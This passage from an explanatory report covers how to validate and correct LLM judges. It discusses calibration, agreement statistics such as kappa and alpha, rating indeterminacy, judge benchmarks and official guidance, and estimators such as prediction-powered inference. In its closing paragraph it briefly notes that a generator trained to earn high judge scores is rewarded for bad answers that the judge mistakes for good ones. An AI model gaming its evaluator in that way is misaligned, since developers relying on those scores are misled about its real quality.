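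A better Brier score didn't always lead to better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab simulated a team that accepts any answer with a probability of at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains lowered many scores below 0.5, so the team accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and its expected loss rose. Anyone who rescales a judge's probabilities should therefore set the threshold again afterwards.

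Twelve of the study's 13 judges have 9 billion weights or fewer, and two very small generators wrote the answers. Each domain had 40 items, 24 for fitting or testing and 16 as local labels. The same items recur across transfers, so 1,176 overstates the amount of evidence. All the judges scored single answers in English and stated their confidence, so the study didn't test pairwise judging or token probabilities. These limits don't affect the proofs, but the harm rates could be quite different for a large dedicated judge.

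### What a claim of calibration must specify

Some developers use "calibration" to mean agreement with reference scores, as *Legal Research Bench* does. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a dedicated judge with a "calibration" term in its reward that penalises the distance between the judge's helpfulness scores and those of Gemini Flash. The term involves no probabilities. Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *SAJA*, fit a "calibration head" that turns a judge's rubric scores into a prediction of human ratings. They report a gain in agreement, with F1 on MT-Bench preferences rising from 78% to 86%.

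Researchers who report a judge's probabilities need to state what those probabilities predict: a match with an answer key, one person's preference, the majority's preference, or the opinion of another model, as with Google's Gemini personas. They also need to specify the judge's version, its prompt and the kind of confidence measured, since J1-Llama-70B's stated confidence is calibrated very differently from its probe. They need to describe the inputs, including the task, its difficulty and the models that generated the responses, and give the source of the labels used for any correction. They should report ECE together with a Brier score or AUROC. For a tested threshold, they should give the target error rate, the chance of exceeding it and the share of verdicts referred to people.

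J1-Llama-70B's probe, fitted on 4,000 labelled pairs from the two PPE datasets, had a low ECE of 0.018 on other pairs from PPE Correctness, measured against answer keys. On RewardBench, the same probe's ECE was 0.140. Saying only that "J1-Llama-70B is calibrated" would therefore mislead anyone who used the probe on pairs like RewardBench's.

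## Checking a judge against human raters

Validating a judge means gathering evidence that its verdicts mean what the people using them think they mean. If a company releases whichever chatbot a judge rates as more helpful, it needs evidence that customers would also find that chatbot more helpful. Qualities such as helpfulness and clarity have no answer key, so people have to supply the reference labels.

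Reliability is the narrower property of giving the same verdict when the same answers come up again. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is reliable but may be useless. But unreliability limits validity. If a judge changes its verdict on 25% of pairs when the answers swap places, at least one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, so it can be right at most 87.5% of the time across both orders. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores varied so much between runs that they were "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

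A judge's consistency can be measured without human labels. Feng and colleagues counted how many of a judge's verdicts on six answers would have to change to remove contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Across 13 judges, this count had a correlation of 0.88 with results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with reference labels. But the judges probably differed in general ability, which helps on both tests, so the correlation is weak evidence for trusting any one of them. Human raters were inconsistent on 33% of pairs in the complex tasks, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its hard pairs. A judge can therefore be more consistent than people and still be wrong about what they find helpful.

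### Agreement and chance

The simplest validation statistic is raw agreement, the share of items that the judge and the raters label the same way. It can mislead badly when one label dominates. Suppose raters label 93 of 100 customer-service answers good and 7 bad, and a judge's verdicts compare with theirs as follows.

| | Raters: good | Raters: bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 89 | 6 |
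| Judge fails | 4 | 1 |

The raters marked seven of the 100 answers as bad, and the judge caught only one of them. It agreed with the raters on 90 answers overall, while a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 93.

The chance correction in Cohen's kappa works as follows:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its 95 passes and 5 fails at random. pₑ is 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.887, so kappa is only 0.12. A judge that failed all seven bad answers and ten good ones would also agree with the raters 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.54.

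Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of good and bad answers. A judge that correctly labels 90% of good answers and 90% of bad answers has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are good, but 0.51 when 93% are. Those two percentages, called sensitivity and specificity, don't change with the mix, so they are worth reporting alongside kappa. Developers also need them to correct a model's score for the judge's errors.

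Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with real judges in *PRIMEAPE*. People compared pairs of answers on five criteria, including safety, and 94.6% of the safety comparisons were ties. Of the twelve judges tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than a baseline that always gives the most common label (68.8% against 66.0%). On safety in Yoruba, three judges were right 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner.

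### When more than one label is reasonable

These statistics assume that each item has one right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what happens when a single rater could find several labels reasonable, perhaps because the instructions don't define "toxic" or because the context is missing. They call this rating indeterminacy, and it is different from disagreement between raters.

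Suppose ten raters consider whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. Two find only "yes" reasonable, four find only "no" reasonable, and four find both answers reasonable. Each rater must choose one answer, and the last four choose "no" to give the commenter the benefit of the doubt. The recorded votes are two for "yes" and eight for "no".

Suppose a developer runs two judges on the comment many times. Judge A is split exactly as the raters are, but it picks "yes" when in doubt, so it answers "yes" in 60% of runs. Judge B finds only "yes" reasonable in 20% of runs and only "no" reasonable in the other 80%. Judge B matches the raters' recorded answers perfectly, while judge A appears to disagree with the raters.

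But a moderator may want to remove any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. Six of the ten raters could, so this comment should be removed. Judge A would remove it, but validation against the forced choices would have selected judge B, which would wrongly keep it.

The record can't reveal the mistake, because it contains only the left side of this equation:

share voting "yes" = (share who accept only "yes") + f · (share who accept both)

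Here f is the probability that an undecided rater picks "yes". The observed 0.2 could come from the raters above, with f = 0, or from a panel with no undecided raters. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal what raters find reasonable only if the form has an option for every combination of labels. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

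Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected by their method. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for rating toxicity and Mistral Small ranked seventh when the researchers compared the judges with forced choices. When they allowed for raters who accept both labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with human ones.

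The 31% is a worst case and rests partly on assumption. The datasets contained only forced choices, so no human rater ever marked every label they found reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried a range of values for the chance that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They took this range from the judges, which they could ask both for a single label and for every reasonable label. For the fluency of summaries, it ran from 0.10 to 0.53. When the assumed chance for human raters was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice metric selected judges nearly as well as the new method. The harm from forced choices in a real project therefore depends on how often its raters find both labels reasonable.

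In the simulations, about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete data. A developer who has only forced choices can still compare the judge's distribution of labels with the raters' distribution, which worked better than comparing the judge's labels with the majority label.

### The same yardstick for judges and people

An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do on the same task. Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with a pooled label, such as the median of several ratings, and compare that with how well the raters agree with one another. This comparison favours the judge because pooling removes much of the raters' random error.

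Suppose three raters each label 80% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. Their majority label is correct on about 90% of items. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, therefore agrees with the majority 74% of the time. Comparing these two agreement rates makes the judge look 6 points better than a rater, although it is equally accurate.

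He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, removed this advantage by measuring people against the same target. They held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. They used three existing datasets about software: 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change) with six each, and 124 pieces of Java code that nine students had rated for readability. For each dataset, they started with the judge that had done best in the original study.

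They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can handle more than two raters and treat a gap of three points on a scale as worse than a gap of one. The table shows five of their nine comparisons.

| What was rated | Judge and pooled label | Raters with one another | Held-out rater and the rest |
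| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit messages: reason for the change | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages: content of the change | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Java summaries: adequacy | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Python summaries: adequacy | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The usual comparison put the judge ahead of people in two of the nine cases, on the reasons for commits and on readability. With the matched baseline, people led in all nine, but their lead on the reasons for commits is only 0.03, and their lead on readability isn't statistically significant because it comes from just 124 pieces of code.

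A judge can also seem to outperform human raters on items chosen because the raters disagreed, since that choice guarantees a low score for the raters but not for the judge. For example, He and colleagues selected the small share of code summaries where all three raters gave different scores for adequacy. On these summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was above 0.4, while a held-out rater's agreement with the others was about zero.

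To measure this effect, they put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to identify disputed summaries. The human led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. Anyone outside the panel would therefore have the advantage that GPT-4-turbo appeared to have.

Newer judges didn't consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored better than the original GPT-4 judge on the content of commits (0.45 to 0.54) but worse on the reasons (0.60 to 0.64). The test was somewhat unfair to the new models because He and colleagues reused prompts that the original researchers had found to work best with older judges on the same data. A prompt written for GPT-5.5 might have done better. The study also didn't include any dedicated judges, so it's unclear whether training for the role would close the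 gap with people.

For a single number to compare judges by, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item, let C be the average distance between two raters' scores, D the average distance between the judge's score and theirs, and R the distance expected from a scorer that ignores the item and guesses according to how common each score is. Then

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C), with w = max(0, R − C)

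A random scorer gets an HCA of 0, and a judge as close to the raters as they are to one another gets 1. If all five scores are equally common, an item rated 5, 5, 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4, 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3, 5 has a weight of 0 because its raters are further apart than random guesses would be. A judge that gives the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60.

GPT-4 scored 0.87 on the reasons for commits, and QwQ-32B, an open Qwen model, scored 0.91. Scores on readability ranged from 0.61 to 1.13 with wide margins of error, because the students agreed with one another hardly more than a random scorer would have, so that dataset can't rank judges. HCA also gives little or no weight to disputed items, so a team that works mostly with such items would learn little from it.

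### The alternative annotator test

A developer usually wants to know whether a judge can take a human rater's place. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this directly. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which uses the test, sets out the procedure:

1. At least three people label the same items independently.
2. The researcher removes one person and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining people, item by item.
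3. A statistical test determines whether the judge agrees with the remaining people at least as well as the removed person does.
4. The researcher repeats this for every person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This answers He and colleagues' criticism of the usual comparison, because the judge and the person are measured against the same target. It doesn't address rating indeterminacy, since each person still chooses one label. Calderon and colleagues also included a cost-benefit parameter to allow for the judge being cheaper, so a judge can win while agreeing slightly less well than the person it would replace.

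When the test uses raw agreement, it also has the weakness of the customer-service example. Suppose 93% of answers are good and each rater mislabels 10% of answers at random. Two raters agree 82% of the time, but a judge that passes every answer without reading it agrees with each rater 84% of the time. With enough items, this judge would score higher than every rater.

The test needs many labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 288 people rated only ten pairs each, too few for the individual comparisons to be informative. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used the minimum of three raters, all graduate students, on two sets of about 70 questions, and its judge beat all three. Such a result shows that the judge can replace those students as raters, but not necessarily members of the public or specialists.

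*AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly takes a random sample of items and a few human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. A chance-corrected measure of agreement would detect the judge that passes everything, which would lower alpha from 0.32 to 0.12 in a panel of three.

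With a standard prompt, 18 judges passed this test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. When each judge used its best prompt, they passed in 95. Results depended heavily on the dataset, so a pass on one task is poor evidence that a judge will pass on another.

The choice of prompt can also inflate a result. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading of students' written answers, reports that for 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the original test. But the study ran about 56 tests per criterion, 5,787 in all, and only 42% were passed. Some combinations may have passed by luck. A developer who tries many prompts should choose one using part of the labelled data and test it on the rest.

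### What judge benchmarks test

A judge benchmark is a fixed set of items with reference labels. Developers can use it instead of collecting their own labels, but the benchmark's labels may not match what the developers want to measure.

| Benchmark | Task | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct | Matters of taste, languages other than English |
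| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 English prompts on chat, safety and reasoning: pick the best of four answers, or recognise a tie | Other languages, separate criteria |
| PRIMEAPE | 2,205 pairs in seven languages, compared on five criteria | Disagreement between raters, specialist topics |

In 2025, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 84.9% on JudgeBench, which suggests that a strong general model can usually pick the correct answer from a hard pair. The score doesn't measure whether GPT-5 can tell which of two condolence letters is kinder.

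PRIMEAPE comes closer to that kind of question. Its criteria are relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average macro-F1 of 49.4, followed by GPT-5 at 46.8 and Qwen3-32B at 46.5. A baseline that always gives the most common label scored 28.3. All twelve judges were general-purpose models, and none was from the latest generation.

These low scores are hard to interpret because only one person labelled each pair, with a second person reviewing the work. Without several independent ratings, there is no matched human baseline, so a macro-F1 of 49.4 could be close to what another person would get or far below it. Raters also seem to have differed in when they called a tie. On naturalness, ties made up 95.1% of labels in French and 2.5% in Hindi. Some of this gap may reflect different answers in the two languages, but a judge is probably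 also losing points for calling ties differently from the rater.

Judge rankings on PRIMEAPE were also unstable. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts for each of the 35 combinations of language and criterion, and the same judge ranked first with all three prompts in only four combinations. A developer who picks the top-ranked judge may be choosing a model that happened to suit the prompt.

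PRIMEAPE is unusual in including written reasons from the human raters, which makes it possible to check whether a judge's explanations are good evidence for its verdicts, and they are not. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the explanations and asked which answer each one favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers identified that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%. The explanations argued coherently for the wrong answer, so a developer who checks only whether a judge's reasoning supports its verdict will miss most of its mistakes.

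### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated evaluation, and took comments until the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the practices include documenting evaluation settings, quantifying uncertainty, sharing item-level results and qualifying claims. All of these matter when a judge model does the scoring.

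The Princeton researchers want the draft to put more weight on repeated runs, which it treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also warn that wrong reference labels can distort measures of calibration more than measures of accuracy. When they removed items with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost every AI agent they tested predicted its own success more accurately. The same could happen with judges, because a confident, correct verdict looks overconfident when the label is wrong.

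The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, gives more specific advice on model graders. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union, and builds on NIST's draft. It asks evaluators to:

- decide explicitly whether automatic grading suits what they want to measure, and consider a simple program instead of a judge;
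- validate the judge against human judgements on a representative sample;
- check the judge for bias and calibration;
- use the same graders, rubrics and scoring criteria for every model they compare;
- keep full logs of the judge's work, with the model versions and prompts.

It also suggests using several judges or rubrics and measuring how well they agree. Agreement between them can't replace human labels, because judges can agree when they share the same errors.

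The advice is sound but leaves the hardest choices to the evaluator. It includes no minimum sample size or level of agreement, no statistic, and no rule for items on which people disagree. An evaluator could validate the customer-service judge on its 100 answers, report 90% agreement and have fully followed the advice on human validation.

A representative sample can also contain too few bad answers to measure specificity well. Catching one bad answer out of seven is compatible with a true specificity of anywhere from under 1% to 58%. Measuring specificity to within about 10 percentage points could take 96 bad answers, which means labelling about 1,400 answers if only 7% are bad. Deliberately adding bad answers to the sample requires much less labelling. This doesn't distort specificity as long as the added answers resemble the bad ones the generator produces, but raw agreement and kappa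 from the enlarged sample no longer apply to ordinary use.

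## Estimating a model's true score with an imperfect judge

Many evaluations report the share of answers that a judge passes as if it were the share that are good. The two differ whenever the judge's mistakes don't cancel out, and grading more answers doesn't close the gap. But a developer who knows how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones can estimate the true share, even without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

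### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of a generator's answers are good, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them. In general,

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

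In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, which is 50% again. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judges.

Lee and colleagues use the same two error rates to show that the direction of the bias depends on the generator. This judge's pass rate is too high for any generator with a true rate below 75% and too low for any above it. A generator with 20% good answers scores 42%, and one with 90% good answers scores 84%, so the measured gap is 42 points when the true gap is 70.

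The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. The customer-service judge that caught one bad answer in seven has a J of 0.10. It passed 95% of the answers. The formula corrects this to the true 93% because the error rates came from those same answers. But if the judge passed 96% of a new batch, the formula would estimate the true rate at 103%.

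The error rates are themselves estimates, which adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure the error rates of the judge with a J of 0.6. If the true rate is 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±9 points, even with an unlimited number of judged answers. The formula removes the bias, but its result here is less precise than ignoring the judge and having people label 200 random answers, which would give an interval of about ±7 points.

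In practice, the corrected estimate is often no more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough to improve on the human labels, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone.

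### Why each generator needs its own error rates

The calculation so far assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every generator's answers. Suppose it is more lenient with one generator, perhaps from its own model family, and its specificity is 0.6 on that generator's answers but 0.7 on all others. If half of that generator's answers are good, the judge passes 0.45 + 0.20 = 65% of them. A developer who applies the pooled specificity of 0.7 would estimate that (0.65 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 58% are good.

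An equally good rival gets a corrected score of 50%, so the correction widens the favoured generator's undeserved lead from 5 points in the raw pass rates to 8. With the specificity measured on the favoured generator's own answers, the formula gives that generator 0.25 / 0.5 = 50%. Developers therefore need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each generator.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key, so the true scores were known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and its raw pass rates put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with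 shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

Gemma 4 31B, a judge from Gemma 3's family, also put Gemma 3 behind, so favouritism doesn't explain the error. With separate error rates for each generator, the estimate for Mistral Large was close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. This reflects the uncertainty better than the shared correction does, but the interval is too wide to be useful for choosing a model.

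Similar error rates don't guarantee a safe comparison either. On maths, the two generators were 0.3 points apart, and their difference in J was small enough to be chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

The judge's prompt affects its error rates too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in a judge's prompt. With mostly "yes" examples, the judge's pass rate on one dataset rose to 29.5 points above the human consensus. An equal skew towards "no" had no such effect. Error rates measured with one prompt therefore can't safely be used to correct verdicts given with another.

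A judge that is weaker than the generators can reverse their ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge that grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers. If several generators get right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong, the judge marks each of those extra correct answers as a mistake, so the best generator gets the lowest score.

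### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a judge doesn't require its sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for sciences such as astronomy and proteomics, where a machine-learning model can supply many cheap predictions and researchers can check only a few. Applied to judges, it combines a large set of judged answers with a small random sample that people have also labelled:

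estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200 answers from the same generator, it passes 122 (61%) and people approve 104 (52%). The judge's pass rate is 9 points too high on the sample, so the model's estimated true score is 60 − 9 = 51%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the sample reveals its average error. A bad judge does widen the confidence interval, and a very bad one can make it wider than with human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight, λ:

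estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

The judge's scores indicate whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. In the example, the judge passed 61% of the sample and 60% of the large set, so the human rate of 52% is probably slightly too high. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method's 51%, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The method uses the data to choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval. For this judge, λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 51.4%. With enough labels, the estimate is essentially never less precise than one based on human labels alone.

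The table compares the methods for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, when the true rate is 50%. Methods that use human labels have 200 labels from a random sample, and methods that use the judge have 10,000 judged answers.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pass rate | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 50% | ±9.1 points |
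| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.5 points |

The raw pass rate is the only wrong estimate, even though it has by far the narrowest interval. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula in large samples, if the labelled answers are a random sample of those being evaluated. They also prove that PPI++ is as precise as any such method can be when verdicts are yes or no.

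The formula has an advantage when the labelled answers come from a different source than the answers being scored. Suppose people labelled answers from an earlier version of the generator, 75% of which were good. At that rate, this judge's false passes and false fails cancel out, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction. For a new version whose true rate is 50%, its estimate is therefore 60%. The formula still gives 50%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. For the same reason, ordinary prediction-powered inference is biased if developers add extra bad answers to the labelled sample.

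PPI++ is the better choice when a fresh random sample of each generator's outputs has been labelled. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with Mistral Large as the judge, it was the only method that put Gemma 3 ahead, though it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8. It probably overestimated the lead because such a weak judge adds almost no information, so the estimate depended on a labelled sample that happened to favour Gemma 3.

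If developers train a judge on the same labels they use to correct it, the judge will make fewer mistakes on those labels than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. The simple solution is to keep some labels out of training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a more efficient method, which divides the labels into several parts, trains a separate model without each part, and uses the omitted part to correct that model. This gave more precise estimates than setting aside a fixed share of the labels.

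Amazon has used prediction-powered inference to decide what to release. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes a shopping service in India whose customers often mix Hindi and English in their searches. The team had two candidate prompts for rewriting these searches and only a few days for labelling. It combined human labels for 100 searches with a judge's verdicts on about 8,400 more, and picked the version that later did best in a live test with customers.

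The gain in precision was smaller in their tests on public data. With 30 labelled searches, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 300 others cut the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.45, about what 50 labels alone would give. With verdicts on 60,000 searches, the standard error was 4.45 again. More verdicts shouldn't make a well-weighted estimate worse, so the increase may be due to the small number of repetitions (50) or a poor choice of λ.

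### How a correction can change the conclusion

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) introduced evalstats, a software package that applies these corrections. In one demonstration, a student is building an AI tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The student adds two dozen rules for plain writing to the tool's prompt, runs the old and new versions on 60 interviews, and has a judge score each piece of feedback out of 25.

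The judge scores the plain version 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the new rules seem to make no difference. The student then labels 15 outputs from each version by hand. The judge's agreement with these labels looks excellent (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but in the corrected estimate the plain version is 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

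Arawjo generated the scores in this example by computer, with a true improvement of 1.5 points and a judge whose bias toward length almost exactly cancelled it. In 60 simulated repetitions, the correction reversed the conclusion about 63% of the time. The example shows that 15 labels per version can be enough to expose a large bias, but it doesn't show how often real judges have one. Fifteen is the minimum evalstats accepts, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

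A second demonstration uses real data, 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 30 essays per topic, the average agreed well with trained human raters (weighted kappa 0.66). A standard test on the uncorrected scores showed a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002). The human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected test (p = 0.31).

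The models had scored one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another 0.06 points too low. With hundreds of essays, these small errors were enough to create a false finding. In Arawjo's simulations of such ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9. Even a small systematic error can look significant when a judge makes few random errors.

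### The limit on labels saved

Correcting a judge takes human labels, so the judge is worth using only if it makes those labels go further. How much further depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that even with unlimited free verdicts, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

For the judge in the table of methods, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are worth at most 320.

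The proof assumes that verdicts and labels are yes or no, and that people label a random sample of the generator's answers. It also assumes that the method treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which prompts cause its mistakes, and that the judge's error rates on the new generator are unknown in advance. A developer could save more labels by reusing error rates from another generator, but would risk the failure that Fiedler found.

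Dorner and colleagues also consider a judge whose agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the generator's true score. If judging a question is as hard as answering it, such a judge is no better than the generator. They prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 for such a judge, so it can at best double the value of the labels.

If 80% of a generator's answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 80% of the time but gives no information about which answers are good. Compared with that judge, a judge that fails some answers gains one agreement for each bad answer it fails and loses one for each good answer it fails. If its agreement is no higher than 80%, at least half of the answers it fails are good.

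In the best case, every answer the judge passes is good, and so are exactly half of those it fails. Out of 100 answers, it would pass 60 good ones and fail 20 good and 20 bad ones. Each human label is then worth 1.6 labels used without the judge, and no judge with 80% agreement or less can do better on this generator. The same algebra gives a limit of twice the true score for any generator, so the factor approaches 2 only as the true score approaches 100%.

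Judges therefore help least with the strongest generators, including new models that outperform their judge, which developers most need to evaluate. When half of the answers are good, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 makes each human label worth up to 1.6 labels. When 90% are good, the judge agrees with people on 88% of answers, but most of the answers it marks as bad are good, and each human label is worth only 1.3.

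In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain was below a factor of 2, often well below, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the factor was slightly above 2 for the weaker Llama 3 70B, but below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. These models are now old, but the proof depends on how the judge compares with the generator, not on how good either is.

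Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2, and aiming for 0.4 or more. When ρ² is 0.4, 30 human labels and 300 judged answers are worth about 47 human labels.

### Whether a dedicated judge can escape the limit

Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit of 2 doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering, or if there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator that is better at judging than the generator is at its task. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises to 2/ε. To reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of ten, a judge would have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the generator.

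That is a necessary condition, and the actual gain is often smaller. The table shows the most one human label can be worth when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True score 50% | True score 70% | True score 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 21 | 9.7 |

Training can move a judge down this table when the criterion is narrow. If the average scores of Zangooei and colleagues' judges (74.5 before training and 90.4 after) correspond roughly to sensitivity and specificity, training raised the value of a label from about 1.3 to 2.8 when half of the answers are good. With the trained judge, the value would still be below 2 for a generator that gets 90% of its answers right.

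*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 24B Mistral judge on 3,349 human labels lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 65.9%. A probe fitted to the original judge's activations with the same labels reached 75.3%. The fine-tuning used a standard recipe with no adjustment to its settings, so a better recipe might have avoided the drop.

On matters of taste, disagreement among human raters limits how much a judge can reduce the number of human votes needed, however well it is trained. The expert raters on MT-Bench agreed with one another 81% of the time when neither called a tie. At that rate, even a judge that knew the exact share of raters who would prefer each answer could not reliably predict a single rater's vote. For a generator that wins half of its comparisons, this judge could make each human vote worth at most 2.6 votes collected without it. A dedicated judge is therefore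 more likely to greatly reduce the need for human labels on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a software call has the right parameters.

Training a judge also takes labels, which reduces the number it saves overall. Developers could instead use 3,349 labels to measure one generator's score directly, to within about 1.7 points. A judge trained on that many labels saves more than it used only if developers apply it to many generators, and they still need a fresh labelled sample from each one to correct the judge's verdicts.

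## How long a validated judge stays reliable

Developers measure a judge's error rates on a labelled sample, so the rates describe its performance on the generators and questions in that sample. They can become outdated in three ways. Newer generators may make mistakes that the judge is worse at catching. Users may ask questions unlike those in the sample. And a developer may train a generator to earn high scores from the judge, in which case the training rewards bad answers that the judge mistakes for good ones.

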